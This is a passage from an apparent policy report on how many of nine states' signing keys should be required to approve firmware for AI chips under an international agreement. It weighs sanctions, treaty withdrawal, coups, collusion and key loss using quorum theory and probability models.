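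Governments generally exempt their own official business from sanctions, and US programmes usually do so. In December 2022 the US Treasury added standing licences to many of its programmes for the official business of the UN and certain other international organisations. An American official who took part in a joint signing would probably be exempt, but a contractor who ran the signing session or a company that repaired the sanctioned state's security module might not be.

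A sanctioned official's signature could also cause trouble. The Treasury warns Americans not to enter into contracts signed by a sanctioned person, even on behalf of an organisation that is not under sanctions. A firmware approval is not a contract, and no regulator appears to have ruled on such approvals. But a cautious chip maker might want official permission before distributing firmware that a sanctioned minister had approved.

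Permission can take a long time. In May 2019 the United States added the Chinese company Huawei to its export-control list, and American firms became unsure whether they could still discuss technical standards at meetings that Huawei attended. The Commerce Department published a rule allowing these discussions in June 2020, thirteen months later, which is longer than four quarterly firmware release cycles.

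Separate keys seem less exposed to this problem, because a sanctioned state can sign at home without anyone supplying it with anything. Signing with a split key requires exchanging messages and perhaps sharing software and technical support, which looks more like providing a service. With either kind of key, sanctions could lead to a permanent loss if the state's module failed and no manufacturer was allowed to sell it another.

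States could exempt signing from sanctions, both in the agreement and in their own laws. This would probably work for sanctions over unrelated disputes, but a legislature that wanted to isolate an enemy could repeal the exemption. Sanctions also tend to hit allies together. If blocs A and C forbade all dealings with bloc B during a war, they would have six of the nine shares, which is enough for a 5-of-9 extension but not for a new release that needs eight or nine signatures.

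### Leaving the agreement, or staying to block it

A state that withdraws from the agreement keeps its key, and chips continue to accept its signatures until an update removes the key from the list. Under 9 of 9, that update needs the departing state's signature, so the state could escape its obligations and keep its veto. Under a lower threshold, the other members can remove the key, but until they do, the departed state's signature can still help a minority of them reach k.

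A state's withdrawal would normally come with some warning. Most international organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year after a state announces its withdrawal, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). That would leave time for several firmware releases before the state left.

Negotiators can also restrict when a state may leave. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) found that the great majority of withdrawal clauses in the treaty-drafting guides it reviewed don't require a state to give reasons. Arms control treaties often do, and they typically allow withdrawal only if extraordinary events have endangered the state's supreme interests, though the state itself judges whether they have. Under the Geneva Conventions, a state that gives notice of withdrawal while at war stays bound until peace. A similar clause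 could prevent a holder from leaving an AI agreement during a conflict, but it couldn't make the holder sign with its key.

Members can also force a state out, sometimes because of how its government came to power. African regional organisations suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after coups. All three then withdrew from the West African bloc ECOWAS, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas interpret as an effort to save face. A suspended holder's key would still work, but the other members would have decided not to use it.

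A state that stays but refuses to cooperate can do as much damage as one that leaves. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard appeals in trade disputes. It had seven seats with four-year terms, and each appeal needed three members. Appointments required consensus, so any government could block one. The United States argued that the body had exceeded its powers and blocked all new appointments from 2017. When two terms expired on 10 December 2019, only one member remained, and the body could no longer hear new appeals.

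The United States stayed in the WTO but refused to let the other governments replace the members whose terms had expired, so an ordinary, predictable loss went unrepaired. The same could happen with chip keys. Suppose that B1's only key burns and that changing the list requires all the other holders to agree. A1 could then block the replacement key indefinitely, perhaps to win a concession on something else. A spare copy would have protected B1 against the fire, and therefore against A1's demands.

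Refusal was easy to recognise at the WTO, because American diplomats came to the meetings and explained their objections. A chip key holder could instead hide its refusal by claiming that its module had failed. A test signature would disprove this, but the holder could decline to make one.

In 2020, the European Union and other WTO members set up a temporary system for appeals among themselves. A group of chip key holders could sign a similar agreement, but it would not give them an alternative, because existing chips would still require k signatures from the old list.

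### How often states leave or governments fall

No one seems to have recorded how often states lose signing keys. The closest statistics cover how often states leave treaties or organisations and how often governments fall to coups, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

Helfer found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, withdrawals came to between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications up to that point, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year. Withdrawals were concentrated in a few treaties, with only 191 of the 5,416 concluded after 1945 (3.5%) ever having lost a member. Helfer notes that governments leave some treaties simply because the treaty is obsolete or a new version has replaced it.

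Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, used a narrower definition, counting only cases in which one state left while the others remained bound. He found 572 such exits between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties. That is about 0.8%, roughly a sixth of Helfer's proportion. Schmidt adds that such exits are rarely a surprise, because threats and negotiations usually come first.

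Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year worldwide, in a dataset of 198 states and 534 organisations. About half of the states that left later returned. By some calculations, states carry out about 10% of their threats to withdraw, so a threat alone is weak evidence that a holder is about to leave.

These averages don't show that withdrawals sometimes cluster, and a cluster matters more for a threshold than a single departure does. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found one peak in 1935–1940, when the Axis powers and several other states left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization, and another in 1949–1952, when the Soviet Union and seven eastern European states left various global bodies. Most withdrawals involve one state with its own complaint, but if the nine holders split into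 similar blocs, a whole bloc could leave within a few years.

The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies. At the historical rate, all the world's states together would take almost twenty years to make that many withdrawals. But most of the 66 don't meet von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's definition of an organisation. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of these are on the list. Some of the other bodies, such as the United Nations University, don't have states as members. Still, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say in *6+1 Questions* (Duck of Minerva, 2026) that future exits may not follow the historical pattern.

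Coups are more common. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. There were around 140 independent states in an average year, so this is about one successful coup per state every four decades. But coups are concentrated in poorer countries, especially in Africa and Latin America, and few of the states likely to hold chip keys have had one recently. The count also covers only attempts from within the state, so it would leave out a foreign operation like the one that removed Maduro.

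None of these figures measures how often states lose their keys. When a state withdraws from a treaty, the same government still controls its key. A coup changes who controls the key, but the new rulers often take over working institutions. Pakistan's army seized power in October 1999, about seventeen months after the country's first nuclear tests, and there is no public evidence that the state lost control of its weapons. If Pakistan had held a signing key, the new government could probably still have used it, though the other holders might have objected to its signature.

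The statistics also leave out fires, failed modules, dead custodians and sanctions, which could take a share out of use while the state remained a member in good standing. Their denominators are wrong for this purpose, because most of the treaties are much less important than an agreement on AI chips would be, and most of the states would never hold a key. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, since a major power has more to lose by leaving such an agreement but can better withstand the consequences. Strict enforcement may not have much effect on whether states leave, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals from it.

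Finally, the number of events is a poor guide to how long a share would be out of use. The statistics count two US withdrawals from UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, but the country was absent for more than twenty years in total, from the 1980s to 2003 and from 2018 to 2023.

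## The limits that capture and loss place on k

Designers can't predict from the historical record how many shares a group of states will lose, but they can choose how many to guard against and work out which thresholds would be enough. Let t be the largest number of captured shares that the scheme should withstand. Let f be the largest number of holders that may fail to sign, whether absent or refusing.

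### The lowest and highest workable k

If the thief or conspirators behind t captured shares must not be able to sign alone, the threshold has to be at least one higher than t:

k ≥ t + 1

If signing must continue without f holders, the remaining n − f have to be enough:

k ≤ n − f

Some value of k satisfies both conditions only if t + 1 is no greater than n − f. In other words, the number of holders must satisfy

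n ≥ t + f + 1

For nine holders with t = 2 and f = 3, k can be anything from 3 to 6. But if the designers wanted to withstand five captures and five losses, they would need at least eleven holders, whatever k they chose.

In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 for protecting a key against both loss and capture. With nine pieces, k is 5. The owners can recover the key after losing four pieces, and an opponent who has copied four of the remaining five cannot recover it. Here t and f both equal k − 1, or 4, so 5 is the only threshold that satisfies both conditions.

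Where states have different numbers of votes, the same inequalities apply to votes instead of holders. Shamir showed how to do this by giving some holders more pieces of a split key than others. In his example, signing a company's cheque takes three pieces, and the president has three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. A thief who steals the card holding the president's pieces can therefore sign alone. Concentrating votes also increases the risk of loss, since a state with three of nine votes could lose all three in one fire.

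### How many holders can block

Blocking a signature takes n − k + 1 holders, one more than Aarne and Petrie's figure of n − k. The difference could matter in negotiations. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, a state that bargained for three votes would need a fourth to block a signature, because the other six holders could sign without it.

The power to block also limits how many losses the scheme can survive. If the agreement lets any v holders block a change by refusing to sign, losing any v holders also blocks changes, because a missing signature has the same effect whether the holder objected or disappeared. The scheme can therefore survive at most v − 1 losses. If every state has a veto, v is 1 and the scheme can't survive any losses. If any three holders should be able to block, k has to be at least 7, and the scheme survives at most two losses.

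Shamir recognised that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group. He suggested choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block action. When n = 2k − 1, as in his scheme, signing and blocking take the same number of holders, so 5 of 9 requires five to sign and five to block.

### Holders who count as both captured and lost

A holder whose key is secretly copied counts towards t but not f, because the thief leaves the original in place and the rightful holder can still sign. A holder whose only key has burned counts only towards f. If an army seizes a holder's working key and its only backup copy, the holder counts towards both, because the army can sign what it likes and refuse to sign anything else.

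Engineers who build fault-tolerant computer systems have the same problem, because a machine under an attacker's control can send false messages or stay silent. They call a participant that may behave in any way *Byzantine*. *UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) sets one limit on the total number of failures and a second, no larger, on how many of those can involve a machine acting wrongly rather than failing to act. A system built for three failures, of which one may involve a machine acting wrongly, keeps working with three crashed machines, or with two crashed machines and one that sends wrong answers.

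*Orcaella* (2026), a design for reaching agreement among computers, counts Byzantine and crashed machines separately. It subtracts both counts from n to find the largest workable threshold, because Byzantine machines may also stay silent. With two captured holders and one destroyed key, either method gives n − 3.

In these inequalities, f follows the first method and includes captured holders who might refuse to sign. A designer who expects three destroyed keys and two seized ones therefore has to set f at 5. With nine holders, k can then be at most 4.

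### Two approvals that conflict

The condition k ≥ t + 1 stops captured holders from signing alone, but they can still help honest holders sign two conflicting documents, such as two firmware releases with different rules for the same months.

Suppose the threshold is 5 of 9 and a war has disrupted communications. A1, A2, A3, B1 and B2 sign a strict release. B2 then tells B3, C1, C2 and C3 that negotiations have failed, and signs a looser release with them. Both releases are valid, although B2 is the only state that cheated. With a threshold of 4, two groups of four with no members in common could sign different releases, so nobody would need to cheat.

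Two approvals contain 2k signatures between them. Only n holders exist, so at least 2k − n of them must have signed both. If up to t holders are willing to sign conflicting documents, this overlap needs to include at least one who isn't:

2k − n ≥ t + 1

That honest holder refuses to sign the second document, so the second document falls short of k. Since k can be no higher than n − f, the left-hand side can be no higher than n − 2f. The number of holders must therefore satisfy

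n ≥ t + 2f + 1

Losses count twice here because the two documents may each be missing a different set of f signatures.

A better protocol for exchanging messages can't get round this limit if messages may take arbitrarily long. Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang proved this in *Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus* (2020) for a task in which one sender distributes a message and all honest recipients must end up with the same one. Applied to eight states with t = 2 and f = 3, their argument divides the states into two honest groups of three and two cheats. Messages between the honest groups are delayed, and each group must be able to act without the other, because the other three states might have disappeared. The cheats and a dishonest sender tell the two groups different things, so each group, together with the cheats, reaches a different result. Eight states are one too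 few because the limit requires more than t + 2f, which is eight here.

With a ninth state, a threshold of 6 works. The scheme survives three losses, because six holders remain. It also stops two double-signers from getting two conflicting documents approved. Each document would need four more signatures, or eight in total, but there are only seven honest holders, and each will sign only one document. Three double-signers would succeed, because each document would then need only three honest signatures, and the six honest holders could supply them.

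The table gives the limits for nine holders at each threshold from 5 to 9.

| Threshold k | Losses survived | Holders needed to block | Captured shares that still can't sign alone | Double-signers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Raising k by one lets the scheme withstand two more double-signers but one fewer lost key. At 6 of 9, a thief needs six keys to sign alone but only three to exploit a split among the honest holders. Designers who consider only outright forgery will therefore overestimate their protection.

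If both documents come to light, the signatures from separate keys, unlike a split key's single signature, also prove which states signed both. Under 6 of 9, there will be at least three such states. The risk of exposure may deter some states, but not one that expects the second document to stay in a hidden data centre.

The overlap argument comes from the theory of *quorum systems*, where a quorum is any group large enough to act for the whole. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, extended it to computers that may give false answers. They studied data stored on many servers and used a single limit for captured and lost servers together. For signed data, they showed that the number of servers must exceed three times this limit, which is the inequality above with t = f. Their quorum size is (n + t + 1)/2, rounded up, which is 6 for nine servers and a limit of two.

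If the servers' data is unsigned, the honest servers in the overlap have to outnumber the dishonest ones, and Malkhi and Reiter's minimum rises to more than four times the limit. For nine servers, the quorum would be 7. Chip approvals are signed, so the smaller number applies.

Clement and colleagues' software needs both of the report's minimum group sizes. It needs t + 2f + 1 machines to agree on the order of incoming requests, but only t + f + 1 to carry them out once the order is settled. With t = 2 and f = 3, that means nine machines for ordering and six for execution. Chip key holders also need the larger group whenever two versions of the rules could compete for approval.

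### Different thresholds for updates and extensions

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, extending the current firmware takes fewer signatures than replacing it. Let u be the number of signatures needed for an update and e the number needed for an extension. A group of u and a group of e have at least u + e − n members in common, so to stop t holders from helping to approve both,

u + e − n ≥ t + 1

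If updates need 6 of 9 signatures and extensions need 5 of 9, the two signing groups may share only two members, so two double-signers are enough. A1 and A2 could join A3 and bloc B in signing a stricter ruleset, then join bloc C in extending the old firmware, which would let some data centres keep ignoring the new rules. Raising either threshold by one would make the smallest overlap three, and two double-signers would no longer be enough.

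Signing an extension resembles reading signed data in Malkhi and Reiter's system. A faulty server there can't alter a signed record undetected, but it can hide a newer one, such as the revocation of a stolen key. A reader must query enough servers to be sure of reaching an honest one that has the newest record. Likewise, holders who sign an extension are in effect confirming that the old firmware is still the latest. If at least one of the holders asked to sign is honest and has signed a newer release, the extension fails.

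The two thresholds also share a limited allowance for losses. Updates survive n − u losses and extensions survive n − e, and by the inequality these two numbers can total at most n − t − 1. For nine holders and two double-signers, the limit is six. Thresholds of 7 for updates and 5 for extensions let updates survive two losses and extensions four. Thresholds of 8 and 4 change this to one and five, which favours keeping the chips running over being able to repair them.

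If updates require all nine signatures, everyone who signs an extension has also signed the update, so the overlap is e and the condition becomes e ≥ t + 1. A 5-of-9 extension rule then stops four double-signers, while Aarne and Petrie's simplest option, an extension with one signature, stops none.

### Which assumptions fit states

Most of this theory concerns computers that exchange thousands of messages a second. The counting applies to any set of signers, but some of the theory's other assumptions need changing when the signers are a few governments that sign monthly or quarterly.

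Malkhi and Reiter set no upper limit on how long a message may take, so nobody can tell a slow server from a dead one. States in peacetime are better able to tell, because they have weeks to contact each other through embassies. Known time limits can also greatly improve protection against conflicting results. The protocol in *Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) withstands cheating by up to two thirds of participants when messages arrive within a known time, compared with one third when they may not.

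The key holders could use their extra time to publish every proposed approval and wait a week before signing. Bloc C would then learn about the stricter ruleset and refuse to extend the old one, even though it had not signed the new one. The thresholds of 6 and 5 would be adequate as long as these notices got through. But a war that removes several holders is also likely to disrupt communication among the rest, so the overlap condition still seems worth meeting.

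Comparing approvals after signing is less reliable because chips in a hidden data centre would stay silent. a16z crypto's *Beyond 51% attacks* explains that the protection a blockchain can achieve depends partly on whether its users communicate with one another or stay silent.

Because firmware expires, f has to include any holder whose government might take too long to decide. Clement and colleagues guarantee progress only while messages arrive promptly, so their system can stall and resume later without violating that guarantee.

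Attackers' motives differ too. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (2023) gives a reason for protecting a cryptocurrency more strongly against conflicting records than against stoppages: an attacker can profit from spending the same money twice but gains little by halting the system. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) accordingly allows for "alive-but-corrupt" participants, who will cheat but won't stop the system.

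A state that secretly extends old firmware for its own data centres fits this description fairly well. It would probably keep signing everything else to avoid suspicion, so it would count towards t but not f. But a state that could bypass the locks on its own chips could gain a lot by halting everyone else's chips. Designers therefore can't rely on captured or dishonest holders to keep signing, and should normally include them in f.

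An honest holder can also double-sign by accident. Clement and colleagues count a machine that crashes and restarts as failed only while it is down, but they require it to resume in a state consistent with its earlier actions. Their machines write each ordering decision to disk before sending it. If a ministry restored its key from a spare copy but lost its record of past signatures, it might sign an extension that conflicted with an update it had already approved. The ministry would need to back up that record as well as the key.

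Captures accumulate, so t has to include every share stolen since the holders last replaced their shares. Replacing the shares resets the count because, as Shamir pointed out, a thief can't combine old shares with new ones.

Finally, a single t treats every set of t holders as equally likely to fail together. Clement and colleagues warn that there may be no feasible defence if one software flaw gives an intruder control of every machine, and the same would be true of nine states that bought the same signing module. Malkhi and Reiter's general method starts instead from a list of the sets that might fail together, such as servers with identical hardware or under the same administration. For each set, any two quorums must share a member outside it, and at least one quorum must avoid the set completely. Designers could use these conditions to write a rule for allied states, but they would first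 have to judge which states might fail together.

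## Choosing k when the risks are estimated

The limits on k usually leave several possible thresholds. To choose among them, designers have to estimate how likely each kind of failure is and how much harm it would do.

Cryptocurrency owners face a similar choice, because anyone with enough of their keys can move the money and no bank can reverse the payment. In *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, Eyal (2021) worked out which combinations of keys are safest to require.

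### Four states of a key

Eyal puts each key in one of four states. A key is *safe* if only the owner can use it, *lost* if nobody can, *leaked* if both the owner and an attacker can, and *stolen* if only the attacker can. An arrangement fails if the owner can't produce an accepted combination of keys, or if an attacker can. Eyal counts it as a failure even when both can, because the two would bid against each other to get their own payment processed first.

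In this model, adding a second key can make failure more likely. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of loss, a 1% chance of a leak and a 1% chance of theft. A single key then fails 3% of the time, while two keys fail about 4% of the time, whether the rule requires both or accepts either. Eyal shows that one key is safer than two whenever the probability of theft is larger than the difference between the probabilities of loss and leak. A single theft locks the owner out if the rule requires both keys, and lets the thief take the money if it accepts either.

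For up to five keys, Eyal calculated the failure probability of every possible rule, including lopsided ones such as "key 1 and either of the others". There are 18 rules for three keys, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Six keys have more than 7.8 million, so beyond five he used an evolutionary search, which starts with random rules, then repeatedly selects the best and makes small random changes to them. Its results were very close to those of the full calculation where he could check them.

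### Odd numbers and unequal keys

With three keys, 2 of 3 is best when loss and leaks are about equally likely. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being leaked, 2 of 3 fails 1.45% of the time, compared with 10% for a single key. The best rule is 1 of 3 if loss is much more likely than a leak, and 3 of 3 if a leak is much more likely than loss.

When theft is the only risk, adding a fourth key to three gains nothing. A 2-of-3 rule already survives one theft, and no 4-key rule survives two. After two thefts, the owner and the thief hold two keys each, so the thief can sign under 2 of 4 and the owner can't sign under 3 of 4. With five keys, a 3-of-5 rule survives two thefts because the owner still has three keys and the thief has only two.

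A small risk of theft also makes an unequal rule best for four identical keys, if loss and leaks are rare and about equally likely. One chosen key can sign with any one of the others, or the other three can sign together. This is the same as giving the chosen key two votes and requiring three votes out of five, which makes the total number of votes odd again.

When keys have different risks, the best rule can also treat them differently. Suppose we replace one of the three keys with 5% risks with a key that is never lost but has a 10% chance of leaking. The best rule then requires that key and either of the others. If the new key instead never leaks but has a 10% chance of loss, the best rule accepts either that key alone or the other two together. Both arrangements fail 1.22% of the time, slightly less often than a 2 of 3 rule with identical keys.

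*Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) finds near-optimal rules for up to twelve keys, and for some numbers of keys these beat every k-of-n rule. It also shows that unreliable keys can be useful. In its example, two good keys that must both sign fail about 2% of the time, and adding passwords that the owner might forget but nobody could guess cuts this to 0.6%. Under the best rule, one such password is enough by itself. By analogy, a state that was often absent but almost impossible to capture could sign alone, but other governments would be unlikely to accept this.

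Schneier (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Access Control*, thought the four key states applied well beyond cryptocurrency. One of his readers asked what state a key is in when its user is also the adversary. This matters for chip keys because a wallet has one owner with one purpose, while the chip key shares are held by nine governments that may work against one another. A colluding government's share fits "leaked" best, since it is available for both proper and improper signing.

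### Nine holders with independent risks

Mouallem and Eyal knew of no public statistics on how often keys fail, so the figures for the nine holders are invented. Suppose that over a decade each holder has a 10% chance of losing its share and a 5% chance of having it captured, that these risks are independent across holders, and that nobody replaces a lost share. A holder whose share is captured can still sign, as with a leaked key.

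Under 9 of 9, signing continues only if all nine shares survive. The chance of that is 0.9⁹, or 39%, which leaves a 61% chance that signing fails. The other rows are calculated by adding the probabilities of each number of losses or captures.

| Threshold | Signing fails | Captors can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 0.006% | 1 in 1,600 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.83% | 1 in 870,000 |
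| 7 of 9 | 5.3% | 1 in 39 million |
| 8 of 9 | 22.5% | 1 in 3 billion |
| 9 of 9 | 61% | 1 in 500 billion |

If capture also stops the rightful holder from signing, as theft does, each holder is unavailable 15% of the time. Signing then fails 14.1% of the time at k = 7, 3.4% at 6 and 0.56% at 5.

Replacing lost shares promptly would lower the risk much more than these differences raise it. If the surviving holders replaced every lost share at the end of each year, 8 of 9 would have a 3.7% chance of failing over the decade instead of 22.5%, and 7 of 9 would have only a 0.09% chance. The chance for 9 of 9 would still be 61%, because replacing a share requires signing, which the first loss makes impossible.

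### When another signature is worth it

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the outcome in only two situations. If exactly k shares have been captured, the captors could sign before and now can't. If exactly k holders are available, they could sign before and now can't. The extra signature is therefore worth requiring as long as

cost of capture × P(exactly k captured) > cost of paralysis × P(exactly k available)

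At k = 5, the probability that exactly five shares are captured is about 0.0032%, and the probability that exactly five holders are available is 0.74%, or 232 times as high. Requiring a sixth signature is therefore worthwhile only if capture would be more than 232 times as bad as paralysis. The best k is 4 if the two are equally bad, 5 if capture is 100 times as bad, and 6 if it is 10,000 times as bad. It rises to 7 when capture is about 40,000 times as bad, and to 9 when it is more than a billion times as bad.

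Each further increase of one in k requires a ratio 171 times higher. This factor is the odds that a holder is available, 0.9/0.1, multiplied by the odds that it has not been captured, 0.95/0.05. Designers therefore don't need a precise estimate of how much worse capture is than paralysis. Someone who thinks it is 500 times worse and someone who thinks it is 30,000 times worse would both choose 6 of 9. The calculation also suggests that the risk of independent thefts is a poor reason to require unanimity. Aarne and Petrie give the better argument, that states fear being outvoted.

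The harm from a failed or captured signature depends on what the signature does. If an extension fails, every chip may lock, while a captured extension only keeps old rules in force, so the two harms might be about equal and the best k would be 4. Captured updates are far worse, which might justify a k of 6. But neither threshold stops even one double-signer, and the rule that weighs these harms doesn't account for that danger.

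Engineers had met the same problem in electrical relays, which can fail to close when they should or fail to open when they should. The economist Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz also applied it to committees that may reject good projects or accept bad ones. Their earlier solution relied on approximations, but Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, found an exact formula. Let p be each holder's probability of loss, q its probability of capture and R the cost of capture divided by the cost of paralysis. The best k is the following number, rounded up:

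K = [ln R + n ln((1 − q)/p)] / ln[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)]

For the nine holders, K is 3.94, 4.84 and 5.73 at the three cost ratios, which again gives thresholds of 4, 5 and 6. The formula applies only if a holder is more likely to be available than captured. Sah shows that otherwise the best rule is always either to accept everything or to require every holder to sign.

Sah also proves that when capture is the worse failure, the best proportion of signers to require falls as the group grows. With a ratio of 10,000 and the same risks, the best rule is 6 of 9 but 10 of 18. Ray and Saraswathi (2025) simplify the problem in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* by treating rules with the same proportion, such as 2 of 3 and 4 of 6, as equivalent. With the invented risks, these two rules perform very differently. Signing fails 2.8% of the time under 2 of 3 and 1.6% under 4 of 6, while the captors'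 chance of success is 0.73% under 2 of 3 and 0.009% under 4 of 6.

In both analyses, designers can use a higher threshold if keys are harder to lose. At a cost ratio of 100, cutting the risk of loss from 10% to 5% raises the best k from 5 to 6. Ray and Saraswathi conclude that the threshold should also rise if keys are harder to steal, but in Sah's formula it falls. For the nine holders at a cost ratio of 10,000, cutting the risk of capture from 5% to 1% lowers the best k from 6 to 5.

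The disagreement comes from the curve Ray and Saraswathi assume for the attacker's chances. On that curve, better security makes each increase in the threshold more effective. If one counts actual holders instead, better security makes the capture of exactly five shares so unlikely that requiring a sixth signature adds almost no protection. Counting holders seems more trustworthy for a group of nine.

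A plain count is also best only under certain conditions, which *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* investigates. If holders have different but independent risks, the same comparison of costs leads to weighted votes, where each holder's weight is ln[(1 − p)(1 − q)/(pq)]. A holder with a 10% risk of loss and a 5% risk of capture gets a weight of 5.1, while one with a 1% risk of each gets 9.2, nearly twice as much. A major power seems unlikely to accept fewer votes than neighbours that protect their keys better, so equal votes may be a reasonable compromise.

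### Blocs that leave together

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions. Eyal left shared causes to future work, giving the example of two employees who defect together. For states, the obvious shared cause is an alliance.

Suppose that each of the three blocs has a 5% chance of leaving as a unit during the decade, and that no holders are lost in any other way. Under 7 of 9, signing stops if any bloc leaves, because only six holders remain. The chance of that is 14.3%. Under 6 of 9, signing stops only if two blocs leave, and the chance falls to about 0.7%. Lowering k to 5 or 4 makes no difference, because only three holders remain after two blocs leave.

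If the nine holders had the same 5% risk but left independently, 7 of 9 would fail only 0.8% of the time. But 9 of 9 would fail 37% of the time, compared with 14.3% when whole blocs leave. Clustering helps a unanimous rule because it makes it less likely that anyone leaves. It also makes it more likely that several leave at once, which hurts the lower thresholds. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) illustrates this with two steps of a computer program that each fail 5% of the time. Correlation reduced the chance that at least one failed from 9.75% to 8.3%, but raised the chance that both did from 0.25% to 1.7%.

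Counting only bloc departures understates the risk that 6 of 9 fails. After one bloc has left, all six remaining holders must sign. If each also has its own 10% risk of loss, there is a 47% chance that at least one can't. With both kinds of loss, 6 of 9 fails 7.8% of the time, and 7 of 9 fails 18.8%.

Replacing lost shares every year, which worked well for independent losses, does little here, because a bloc's departure immediately stops a 7-of-9 scheme from signing. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010) reports the same effect in a study of Google's storage systems, which included files stored in nine pieces, any six of which were enough to rebuild the file. Recovering 10% faster cut the time that data was unavailable by 19% when there were no correlated failures, but with correlated failures, recovering 90% faster cut it by only 6%.

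Replacing the first lost share at once is still worthwhile. Delaying repairs to a stored file is unsafe, as *correlated failures* (2021) points out, because the first failures make others more likely before the repair is finished. Someone who assumed that failures were independent might wait until a third piece of the file had failed if the system could tolerate four. A holder's departure at the start of a war would be a similar warning that others may disappear.

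### Blocs captured together

At 6 of 9, two colluding blocs can sign anything over the third bloc's objection. A threshold of 7 or more prevents this, but then losing a single bloc stops signing, so no simple threshold over nine holders can protect against both. The limits on k give the same result, since withstanding six captures and three losses takes at least ten holders.

The choice therefore depends on how likely these events are. Suppose each bloc has a 2% chance of being captured as a unit, perhaps because a dominant ally coerces the other two. The next table combines this with the 5% chance that a bloc leaves and the earlier risks to individual holders. The last two rows show rules that count blocs, where a bloc signs when two of its three members sign.

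| Rule | Signing fails | Captors can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 5 of 9 | 2.3% | 0.31% |
| 6 of 9 | 7.8% | 0.13% |
| 7 of 9 | 18.8% | 0.018% |
| 8 of 9 | 33.6% | 0.0017% |
| 9 of 9 | 66.8% | 0.0008% |
| Any two blocs | 1.7% | 0.22% |
| All three blocs | 21.3% | 0.0020% |

With a threshold of 6 of 9, the captors are now more than a thousand times as likely to succeed as they were with independent risks. If capture and paralysis are equally bad, thresholds of 4 and 5 are almost equally good. If capture is 100 times worse, 6 and 7 are almost equally good, and if it is 10,000 times worse, the best threshold is 8 instead of 6.

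The best thresholds change mainly because of the 2% chance of joint capture. The blocs also add a little to each holder's total risk, but the best thresholds would still be 4, 5 and 6 if every holder had this same total risk and failed independently. They would also be 4, 5 and 6 if we added only the bloc departures, without any joint capture. With independent captures, 6 of 9 was already so safe that requiring more signatures gained almost nothing, but this is no longer true once three shares can be captured at once.

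The best k is also much more sensitive to the costs. Raising k from 6 to 7 becomes worthwhile at a cost ratio of about 97, and from 7 to 8 at about 900, so a rough guess at the costs is no longer enough to choose k.

Rules that count blocs do better than comparable plain ones. Requiring any two blocs beats 5 of 9 on both risks. Requiring all three gives captors about the same chance as 8 of 9 but fails much less often. However, requiring all three gives each bloc a veto, and losing any one bloc still stops signing. Rules that count blocs also depend on the designers drawing the blocs correctly. If B3 quietly allied itself with bloc A, a rule that counted it in bloc B would give the wrong protection.

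### Whether more holders help

When nine holders can't protect against both risks, adding more can help, but how much depends on where the new holders come from. The next table compares three ways of enlarging the group under the same risks.

| Arrangement | Signing fails | Captors can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 9, three blocs of three | 7.8% | 0.13% |
| 7 of 12, three blocs of four | 3.3% | 0.15% |
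| 8 of 12, three blocs of four | 8.8% | 0.12% |
| 7 of 12, four blocs of three | 2.4% | 0.07% |
| 8 of 12, four blocs of three | 5.6% | 0.01% |
| 7 of 10, three blocs of three and one unaligned state | 8.9% | 0.02% |

Adding a fourth member to each of the three blocs partly protects against individual fires and coups, so 7 of 12 fails less often than 6 of 9. But if signing can survive one bloc's departure, captors who control the other two blocs can also sign, so their chance can't fall below 0.12% however many allies join the existing blocs. Adding a new, independent bloc removes this limit. With four blocs, 8 of 12 has a lower risk of both failure and capture than 6 of 9.

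Compared with 7 of 9, adding a single unaligned state more than halves the chance that signing fails and raises the chance of capture only slightly. But two colluding blocs would need its signature, and so would two honest blocs after the third had left. This would make the state an obvious target for bribery or coercion, so 5% is probably too low an estimate of its risk of capture.

If all the holders use the same signing module, a single flaw could expose every key. If the chance of such a flaw is 1%, the captors' chance of being able to sign is at least 1%, whether the rule is 6 of 9 or 20 of 20. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a paper about groups of AI agents that vote, contains a general proof that adding members at a fixed threshold can't remove dependence on a shared cause.

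Having several suppliers helps, but it also matters which holders share one. Suppose there are three suppliers, each with a 5% chance that all its modules stop working, and each bloc has a 5% chance of leaving. Counting only these events, 6 of 9 fails 2.7% of the time if each supplier serves one bloc, and 3.3% if each serves one state in every bloc. The second arrangement fails more often because one departing bloc and one failed supplier always remove five holders, while in the first they may remove the same three.

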